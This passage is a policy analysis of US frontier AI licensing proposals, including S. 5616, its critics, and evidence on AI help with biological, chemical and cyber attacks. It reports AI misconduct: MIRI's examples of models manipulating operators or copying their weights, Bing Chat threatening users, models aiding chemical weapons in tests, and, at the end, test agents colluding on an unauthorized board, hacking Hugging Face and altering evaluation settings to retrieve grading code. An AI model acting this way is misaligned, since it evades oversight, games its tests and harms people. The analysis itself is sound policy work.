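While developing the model, the company must follow the office's standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. It must also follow separate cybersecurity standards for protecting the model's weights, and it must report on both. The red-teaming standards may address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

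#### The test and the notice

Before release, the company evaluates the model itself, using a test designed by the office. The sponsors called it a "take-home test." It measures whether the model increases the danger above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of these threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model." The senators use this baseline to answer the point about information on the internet, since it already includes what someone could do with search engines, textbooks and smaller AI systems.

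The baseline excludes every covered model, including those already on the market, so a company could not pass by showing that its model gave no more help than a rival's. Without that rule, companies could use each release to justify the next, and the permitted level of danger would gradually rise.

The company then sends the office a written notice and its test results. Because the company tests its own model, it might not try very hard to find problems if it is eager to release it. The test is supposed to be usable for examining the model's training data and weights. The office may ask for any further materials it considers necessary for a review, but the bill does not require officials to repeat the test.

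#### The review

After the notice arrives, the under secretary can choose whether to start a review. In a review, officials grade the company's results against a standard scoring guide, consult other agencies where appropriate, and decide whether the company has done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. They have 90 days from the date the office accepts the notice. The bill sets no deadline for accepting it, so a slow or cautious office could gain some time before the 90 days begin. The company must hear the result within five days after the review ends.

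FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window for its review. That is clearly the intent, but the bill contains no explicit duty to wait. Read strictly, it would let a company run the test, send the notice and release the model the next day. Commerce could close this gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allows but does not require. The gap matters most for open-weight models, because an unfavorable review would come too late once people had downloaded the weights.

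The sponsors also promised a "presumption of approval," which the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) lists among the bill's provisions, but the phrase does not appear in the bill's text. The phrase fairly describes what happens when officials do nothing, because the company can then go ahead. It fits less well once a review has begun, because the under secretary then has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the bill has no instruction to favor the company in a close case.

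#### Prohibition and appeal

The under secretary may prohibit deployment after finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security, and must notify the company within the same five days. If the office missed that deadline, it would apparently lose the power to ban the model based on that review. Officials must also check whether the company has followed the rest of the law, but breaking other rules is not by itself a ground for a ban, so a company with poor cybersecurity could be fined and still release its model.

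A banned company must receive an explanation, along with any technical feedback the under secretary thinks appropriate. It can then submit new material and ask for another review, which the office must prioritize and complete within 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A company that used every stage in turn could wait about nine months, even with no delay between stages. The bill has no special provision for court review, although companies can generally sue over final decisions by federal agencies.

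A ban would cover only deployment, which the bill defines as releasing the model, selling it, or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. The developer could still use the model internally, for example to write software or to help develop its successor.

#### Penalties

Anyone who knowingly deployed a banned model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For other violations, the office would have to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal later made $1 million a day the minimum in their own bill. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

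The prison term applies only to defying a ban. The office can issue a ban only after a review, which it can start only after it receives a notice. So a company that never sent a notice could release a dangerous model without committing this crime. It would face fines and perhaps a court order, while executives who sent the notice and then defied a ban would risk prison.

The Center for AI Policy thought that the bill would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." The claim about innovation is plausible for models that officials chose not to review. But a three-month review could hurt a company whose competitors were releasing new models, so the effect on innovation would have depended heavily on how often the under secretary used the power.

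### What changed between April and December

| | Framework (April 2024) | S. 5616 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Sellers of chips and cloud computing | Report large purchases or usage; vet customers, especially foreign ones | Vet foreign customers; report on compliance and on suspicious customers or transactions |
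| Data centers | No separate rule | Owners of the largest report who owns them and where they are |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight entity | No notice required |
| During development | Safeguards against the four risks; cybersecurity standards | Standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity, with reports on both |
| Evaluation | Required, but no decision on who runs it | Developer runs a test designed by the office |
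| Before release | Developer must obtain a license | Developer sends notice and results; office may review and prohibit |
| How widely a developer may share the model | Depends on the tier of its license | No tiers |
| Oversight entity | Four candidates | New office in the Department of Commerce |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a banned model |
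| Budget | None specified | $50 million |

The biggest change was that S. 5616 would have let a developer release its model if an overworked office failed to start a review. Under licensing, a developer has to wait until officials approve the model. The change was easier on companies, and it left the government responsible for noticing a dangerous model in time.

Dropping the tiers also removed an intermediate option. Under the framework, officials could have allowed a company to offer a model to vetted customers but barred it from publishing the weights. The bill counts both kinds of release as deployment and gives officials only the power to prohibit deployment. They might have reached a compromise informally by telling the company in their feedback what sort of release would pass a second review, but the bill does not provide for approval with conditions.

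The bill dropped the framework's requirement for notice before training, but it would have required owners of very large data centers to report them. This would cover companies that build their own data centers, which the framework's rule on sales and rentals might have missed. But the reports would contain only the location and the owner's name, so the government would not learn from them what anyone was training there. The bill also narrowed sellers' duty to vet customers so that it applied only to foreign ones.

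Commerce might have been able to restore some of the missing notice through regulation. The bill treats a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a covered training run, and developers must report on their red-teaming and cybersecurity. If the department had made those reports due early enough, it would have learned about a new model while the company was still training it.

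## Critics who wanted less regulation and critics who wanted more

Opponents of licensing mostly wrote in 2023, in response to Sam Altman's testimony and then to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Many of their objections also apply to the Romney group's later proposal, though some are weaker against a plan that would cover only a few enormous models. The groups that thought Congress was doing too little wrote mostly about the Romney framework and the two later bills.

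### The case against a license

The most common complaint was that a license would protect the companies already ahead. After the May 2023 hearing, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) makes the same argument about Blumenthal and Hawley's plan. It argues that large companies can afford the fees and lawyers and can influence the requirements, while a start-up may find it easier to sell itself to one of them than to comply. Reason considered this ironic because some of the senators behind the plan are among the loudest critics of concentration in the technology industry. Hawley, for example, spent much of the September hearing attacking Microsoft, whose president was the license's firmest supporter.

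Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, mostly lawyers and computer scientists from Stanford, examined the Blumenthal–Hawley license and other proposals in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They share the worry that licensing would favor incumbents and point to the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market was $1.141 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a license because it estimates research and development spending, some of which a company would need without any regulator. The objection is stronger against the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which would have licensed facial recognition and set no minimum size, than against the Romney group's, whose threshold already exempted anyone who could not pay for a huge training run.

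The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that governments could enforce a licensing requirement. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they point out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement, so officials would have to find them by watching data centers for large training runs. This gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, took two months on 384 chips, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the surveillance that enforcement would need as "Orwellian," according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating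 Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

Falcon would have fallen far below the Romney group's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if its chips had run at their top speed, about 312 trillion operations per second each, the whole training run would have used roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible. But they thought it would help for a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability would keep falling until there were too many developers to police.

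Critics can be right both that nobody can enforce a license and that it would entrench the leading companies, if American start-ups obey the law while criminals and foreign developers ignore it. Even then, fewer people would have the most dangerous models, which is much of what supporters want from a license.

People who build open models also worried that restrictions would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restrictions would leave the technology to those rich enough to train a model or unscrupulous enough to steal one. He thought such groups could become more powerful than any state. Narayanan and Kapoor added that depending on a few models is risky. If thousands of apps use the same model, they share its security flaws, and if every employer uses it to screen résumés, all of them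 may reject the same applicant.

The Romney group's tiers would have partly answered this objection by letting developers release low-risk models as open source. They would have done little about foreign models, because an American license could not have stopped a company in China from publishing its models' weights. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*.

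#### Regulating uses instead

The R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, written in late 2023, calls Blumenthal and Hawley's plan the most extreme in Congress. R Street wanted the government to regulate what AI systems do, based on evidence of actual harm, rather than how companies build them. It pointed out that computers had also changed nearly every industry, but Congress never set up a Federal Computer Commission, and the existing agencies and courts adapted.

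R Street preferred a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, under which companies would assess the riskiest systems and certify them against federal standards. That bill would also let the Department of Commerce bar a company that broke the rules from deploying its system, so it was closer to S. 5616 than R Street's language about extreme proposals suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar exception, opposing general rules but accepting targeted ones for harms "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible." The Romney group worried about the same kind of harm but claimed only that it was possible.

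Guha and colleagues made a more technical argument for focusing on uses. Crash tests work because their designers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no particular task, so officials would have to choose the tests before they knew what people would do with it. Developers also update their models often, and the law would have to specify which updates need a new license. The Food and Drug Administration has started to approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance, but each of those devices has a narrow purpose.

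The audits in Blumenthal and Hawley's plan would face a similar problem. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, to take effect in January 2023. The city twice delayed enforcing it after receiving many comments and requests for clarification, even though the law covered only one kind of software and one kind of harm.

Experts on drug regulation also had doubts. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell warned that a simple copy of the FDA's approval system would suit frontier models badly. Almost a year after Blumenthal and Hawley asked Congress to require licenses, *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a design for approving frontier models and noted that nobody had yet published a comprehensive one.

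Techdirt, a technology blog, objected to their liability proposals too, because a company might have to pay for content that a user told its model to produce. Techdirt's *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* predicts that licensing, liability and audits would kill American AI innovation and hand it to China. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* lists licensing as an example of "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials act before they understand the problem.

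#### Senator Cruz

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had more power over the outcome than any of these writers. He was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which received both bills, and had become its chairman by the time Hawley and Blumenthal introduced theirs. In a September 2023 statement published by the committee, *Sen. Cruz: AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, he called licensing regimes "extremely onerous" and proposed that Congress "pause before we regulate." He argued that existing laws, such as those on credit reporting and civil rights, already covered many uses of AI, and that Congress understood the technology too poorly to improve on them.

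In July 2024 remarks released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz expanded on his argument that the rules would serve the industry. He said that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and said that nobody had seen such damage. There has still been no such catastrophe, although companies have since disclosed that their models broke into real computer systems. Cruz wanted narrow laws against proven harms, such as his bill with Klobuchar on fake explicit images of real people, which Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted to prohibit. In September 2025, as chairman, he promoted a bill to help AI developers get around outdated federal regulations, according to a committee release.

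### What supporters of licensing answered

The most detailed defense of licensing appeared in July 2023, before either framework. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that a frontier model may have dangerous abilities its developer has not noticed, that misuse is hard to prevent once the public has access, and that copies can spread quickly. On this view, a fine after a catastrophe would come too late. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which left it open to the charge of protecting incumbents.

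This reasoning is also a reply to people who would regulate only how AI is used. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, accepts use-based rules for most systems. For example, financial regulators can oversee a model that only makes financial predictions. But when schools, hospitals, banks and the military all use the same model, it is hard to determine which agency or law should govern it.

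Anderljung and colleagues accepted several of the critics' points. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be too burdensome, which counts against Blumenthal and Hawley, who gave GPT-4 as an example of a model to license. They agreed that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before regulators take jobs with companies they oversaw. They also excluded narrow systems and recommended targeted laws for them instead. One such system, a drug-discovery program, had generated more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules. Guha and colleagues cited the same program to show that a focus on large language models might miss the danger.

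Anderljung and colleagues thought that the government might need to license the development as well as the release of the most dangerous models, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies can use it internally. They found precedents in aviation and biology. The United States requires special certification to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules, and accept inspections.

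The frameworks did not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about enforcement. But licensing that worked for only a few years could still be valuable if governments and companies used that time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a given model becomes less dangerous as society's defenses improve, and that safe AI models could help improve them. Someone who expects no useful preparation in those years will not think licensing is worthwhile.

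Licensing also raises constitutional questions, since some people regard a model's code or output as speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give code and output some protection but does not rule out licensing. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because that interest brings a right to fair procedures.

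Supporters gained another argument on June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this a "de facto licensing regime," imposed without due process for the company. Yet an executive order issued that month, which set up voluntary federal testing, barred any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing, according to a Hoover Institution paper. S. 5616 would at least have given a company a deadline, an explanation and an appeal. Bullock prefers a middle course, a much-revised version of a House draft under which the government would license outside auditors instead of models.

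### Danger without a malicious user

Other critics thought the license covered too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing alone is not enough, especially if it applies only to systems above a certain capability level. MIRI, which later welcomed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, accepted the Romney group's focus on the most advanced models but thought the senators had overlooked the worst thing those models might do.

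MIRI responded to the framework on May 17, 2024, the last day for comments. Its summary, *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), commends the senators for addressing extreme risks and asks them to look beyond misuse. In the full letter, MIRI (2024) wrote that as AI systems approach and then surpass human performance at most mental tasks, even a well-meaning user could cause a catastrophe. Developers don't understand their models' inner workings well enough to predict how the models will behave in new situations. MIRI's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. The harm was minor, but Microsoft had neither intended nor expected it, and a more capable model acting with less supervision could do much more harm.

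MIRI called this "risk from model autonomy." Its examples were a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, manipulating the people running it, or copying its own weights to a less secure location. MIRI was asking Congress to require testing for such behavior, which two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised to do.

MIRI's main request was that developers evaluate models for risks from autonomy during development as well as before release. A license to deploy comes too late if a model can cause harm while the company is still training or testing it. Testing for autonomy is also harder than testing for misuse. Experts can check for misuse by choosing some dangerous tasks and seeing whether a person can accomplish them with the model's help, but to check for autonomy they need to know the full range of what the model can do. MIRI admitted that nobody yet had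 a scientific way to establish this and that finding one would probably take significant new research.

MIRI had four other requests:

- Security standards should guard against a model that tries to copy itself out, as well as against human thieves.
- The compute threshold should fall over time, since the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months.
- Regulators should not rely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it. They should assess a model intended for open release as if it had no such training.
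- Outside auditors should check both safety and security, because AI companies should not be "grading their own homework."

S. 5616 did not adopt the main request, since its standards and test cover only weapons and cyber risks. The sponsors took nearly the opposite position from MIRI on audits and let companies test their own models.

Some groups worried about extreme risks supported the bill anyway. In a release by MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment." Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the bill does not require anyone to test for it. A misaligned model might still fail the bill's test if it could help someone make a weapon, but a model that was good at deceiving its developers could pass if it was bad at biology.

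The Center for AI Policy published a much broader model law a week before the Romney framework came out. The announcement, reproduced in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, calls it a comprehensive system for regulating advanced AI. Eight months later the center still strongly praised the narrower S. 5616. It acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass in that Congress but recommended it as a blueprint for the next.

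In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked for considerably more regulation in its response to a report by the Senate working group to which the Romney group had addressed its letter. Under its plan, a developer would have to prove that an advanced model was safe and beneficial before getting a license, so any serious doubt would count against release, the reverse of the default in S. 5616. The plan would cover a model that met any one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations (a tenth of the senators' figure) or 100 billion parameters. Developers of the most advanced systems would be strictly liable for harm. In effect, the plan combined Blumenthal and Hawley's interest in lawsuits with a stronger version of the Romney group's license.

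#### MIRI on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A 2025 MIRI post, which gives its author's personal views, praised S. 2938 for addressing loss of control and superintelligence but identified two main gaps. Developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, a problem MIRI had also raised with the Romney group. The bill also did not require planning for superintelligence developed abroad, which could be just as dangerous to Americans. The post called for the Department of Energy's recommendations to Congress to include how the United States could get assurance about AI development in other countries, most likely through verifiable agreements.

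MIRI concedes in its post that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. It sees value in the trained staff, the regular reports, and a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary." Free-market critics fear this kind of precedent. In 2026 Reason complained that Hawley wanted companies to submit their models for "potential nationalization" before getting permission to deploy them. That overstates the bill, which treats nationalization only as an option to study. But Reason and MIRI agree that a testing program could lead to stronger measures.

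#### Why the Romney group might have kept to misuse

Judging from their statements, the four senators would probably reply to MIRI that a narrow aim made agreement possible. They called their framework a "starting point," according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed. Weapons were familiar to senators concerned with national security. Loss of control was easier to ridicule, as Cruz had shown when he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering."

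The need for bipartisan agreement is a weaker explanation than it seems for why the Romney group left out autonomy. Blumenthal and Hawley had agreed across party lines on a much broader framework, and later on a bill that covers loss of control. The Romney group could also have added autonomy as a fifth risk without touching deepfakes, discrimination or the other subjects it wanted to avoid. It may have found the evidence for misuse more convincing.

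### The facts in dispute

Blumenthal and Hawley, the Romney group, the opponents of licensing, and groups such as MIRI disagree partly about facts and partly about values, including how much risk is acceptable and how far to trust the government.

One question is how much a model adds to what people can already do. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered pointers on pandemic pathogens similar to those MIT students had obtained from chatbots, and suggested that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. The Romney group answered that a model can also guide beginners. If Guha and colleagues are right even about future models, the Romney group's case for a license mostly fails. Much of Blumenthal and Hawley's case would still hold, because it also rests on concerns about deepfakes, privacy and children.

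Another question is whether models will seriously defy their developers, and whether they could do so before release. If they could, a check at release would come too late, and both bills have the gap that MIRI described. If models do harm only when people misuse them, the Romney group chose the right target and Cruz is right that humans are responsible.

MIRI and the opponents of licensing agree that the compute needed to train a given model is falling fast, but they draw opposite conclusions. At MIRI's rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. MIRI would lower the threshold to keep up, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect that doing so would eventually mean policing far too many people.

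Licensing depends on tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators could define such tests without knowing a model's uses, and MIRI thought the science needed for them did not exist. Opponents of licensing see this as a reason not to give officials a veto. The Future of Life Institute would instead keep a model off the market until its developer could show that it was safe. The plan in S. 2938 to test first and decide about licenses later makes sense if the tests improve faster than the models.

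## How strong was the national security case?

The Romney group's framework depended on two claims. The first was that advanced AI models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems. The second was that foreign adversaries would steal American models, or buy the computing power to train their own. If the first claim is wrong, the second matters much less, since the theft of a model without those capabilities is mostly a commercial loss. Much of Blumenthal and Hawley's case doesn't depend on either claim.

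### What the senators heard

The Romney group drew on the hearing Hassan and Romney held on September 19, 2023. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), lists the witnesses as Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies; and Dewey Murdick, executive director of CSET. All three had worked on technology and security in the government.

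Alstott made the strongest claim. He testified that existing AI could help non-state actors carry out a biological attack that would cause a pandemic, and that without safeguards, better models would eventually allow one person acting alone to kill millions. He thought biology was a special case because causing a pandemic requires nothing as scarce as the fissile material in a nuclear bomb, so lack of knowledge had been one of the last barriers.

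When Hassan asked him directly about the risk, Alstott was more careful. He said researchers were still working out how large the risk was. RAND was running an experiment on this question, but he could not discuss the intermediate results. He also mentioned some fairly recent "close-ish calls" with biological weapons in the classified record, which the public cannot check.

Allen's argument was mainly about biotechnology getting cheaper and easier to use, and less about AI models. The American biological weapons program in World War II employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with only a handful of trained staff. It failed but completed many of the steps, and Allen pointed out that gene editing had since become much easier. On AI, he said that the rules on dangerous pathogens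 cover only listed ones, and a model might help someone design a pathogen that is on no list.

Murdick was doubtful. He told the senators that "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. If he was right, something other than a lack of information stops most would-be attackers, and a chatbot that supplies information removes only a minor obstacle.

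Alstott thought that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, as the Department of Transportation could with self-driving cars. But he thought no part of the government had clear authority to stop a company from releasing a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested giving that authority to an independent agency or to the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. The framework later included all of these except Homeland Security among its four candidates.

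Alstott also recommended six measures. The senators adopted versions of three: reports on large concentrations of computing power, protection of frontier models from theft, and an assessment of each model for threats to national security. They left out his two proposals on gene synthesis, which would have required suppliers to vet customers and screen orders. All three witnesses had supported better screening in some form, and it was the measure they came closest to agreeing on. Screening may have belonged in a different bill, but it would also have helped stop attackers who had never used AI.

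By December 2024 the senators had put their evidence into five findings at the start of S. 5616. The findings cite warnings from the Defense and State departments, the intelligence community, Argonne National Laboratory and others. The last one cites the September hearing as testimony that models could assist in creating extreme risks and that the government "may lack authorities" to respond. The findings leave out Murdick's doubts and cite no experiments, although two had been public for almost eleven months. They also do not mention the theft of models, even though the bill has a section on preventing it.

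However, the senators were careful about timing. They wrote in the findings that terrorists or hostile states "could one day" use advanced models to cause widespread harm. The Office of Senator Jack Reed had used the same three words in April. A claim about future models is hard to refute with tests of present ones. This is a strength if the danger is coming, but it also makes the claim less useful for judging when the danger has arrived.

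### Two experiments from January 2024

RAND published the results of its experiment in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan for viability on a nine-point scale.

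The teams with AI did slightly worse, averaging 3.30 against 3.52 for the others, but chance could easily explain the difference. No plan was good enough to carry out. One of the models refused so many questions that its users often went back to Google.

A team of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards joined the exercise later and received the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues traced the biological part of its success to careful reading of the scientific literature. The team also skipped the final round of scoring, and that round lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

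This result from Alstott's own institute was evidence against his statement about existing AI, but not strong evidence. The comparison group had only four teams, so the experiment could have missed all but a very large effect, and the authors acknowledged that a team's makeup probably mattered much more than whether it had a model. The experiment also tested only written plans. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated its results when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

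OpenAI released a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on January 31, 2024. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

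GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI still thought the model might help experts find information, and warned that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects. The participants spent about three hours on their answers, whereas a real attacker could take months. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, though it did not claim to have shown that GPT-4 was safe.

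When the senators published their framework in April, the best public experiments had found that current models gave little or no help to someone planning harm, and that the existing literature was already quite useful to such a person. This evidence could not have justified a license for the models of 2023, so the senators were right to write about future models.

### Biology since 2025

Later researchers tested whether AI could help people do laboratory work, not just write about it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use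 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is probably the best evidence for Murdick's position, since participants with AI could ask it for as much advice as they wanted and most still failed.

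So few participants finished that the final count is weak evidence about smaller effects. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success) to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have helped novices modestly, but they almost certainly did not make novices several times more successful.

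One explanation for this result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing something. The other is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested the second explanation on one task by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of these 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

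That number is much less reassuring. Many of the novices failed before their manual skill was tested, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled those novices. But nobody has repeated the full trial with the newer models. Better advice should produce more successes, though some of the people who went wrong early would presumably have failed at the lab work anyway.

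Rodriguez and Mak's organization, SecureBio, works on preventing biological threats, and some of its scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is poor protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work, which gives their view some weight, though it is informed opinion rather than measurement.

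The gains are clearer on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 out of 1. Experts seem to benefit too. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a biological catastrophe when they had its model, and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Experts tested by OpenAI two years earlier had gained much less from GPT-4.

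The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a similar gap between knowledge and practice. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the models it tested had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a laboratory design from start to finish. A week before that report, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

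Some companies have acted without waiting for proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on extra protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called this a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. The company has also looked for misuse among its customers, and Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases were biological, and the company banned accounts as a result, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

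These five cases are hard to interpret. Volz explains in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The users were also scientists, whereas the senators had been especially concerned about tools that help non-experts. The trials with experts suggest that trained people may be the ones to worry about first, because they can recognize a bad answer and already know how to work in a laboratory.

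The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, or about one in 5,800. The median number of deaths was zero. But a single attack that caused a pandemic would make that record irrelevant, which is why the senators treated a rare event as a reason to require a license.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

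The public evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in some tests where the models operated a computer. The tests show that the models' safeguards failed, but not that the help would have made a difference to anyone, which a trial with a comparison group would measure.

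The case is weaker still for nuclear weapons because, as Alstott himself had pointed out, a model can explain physics but cannot supply enriched uranium. A government with a nuclear program might save time by using AI, but it already has physicists. The public record contains nothing on nuclear weapons comparable to the trials in biology, though officials may know more because much of the relevant testing is classified. The senators gave the nuclear and biological risks the same weight.

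### Attacks on computers

For cyberattacks, there is evidence from a real operation rather than only from volunteers playing terrorists. In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity by a group that it concluded, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. Fortune (2025) reported that the group had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world. The attackers used the model to carry out much of the operation, whereas earlier hackers had mostly asked AI for advice.

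CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covered a November 24, 2026 report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

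AI clearly helps attackers, but that does not show that it helps them cause a catastrophe. The Romney group wanted a license to address extreme risks. An increase in ordinary break-ins, most of them preventable, is a serious problem but a smaller one. The British agency also found that attackers were using cheap open models, and a law limited to the largest American models would not have covered some of these.

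In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, with no criminal or foreign government behind the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

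METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings, and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

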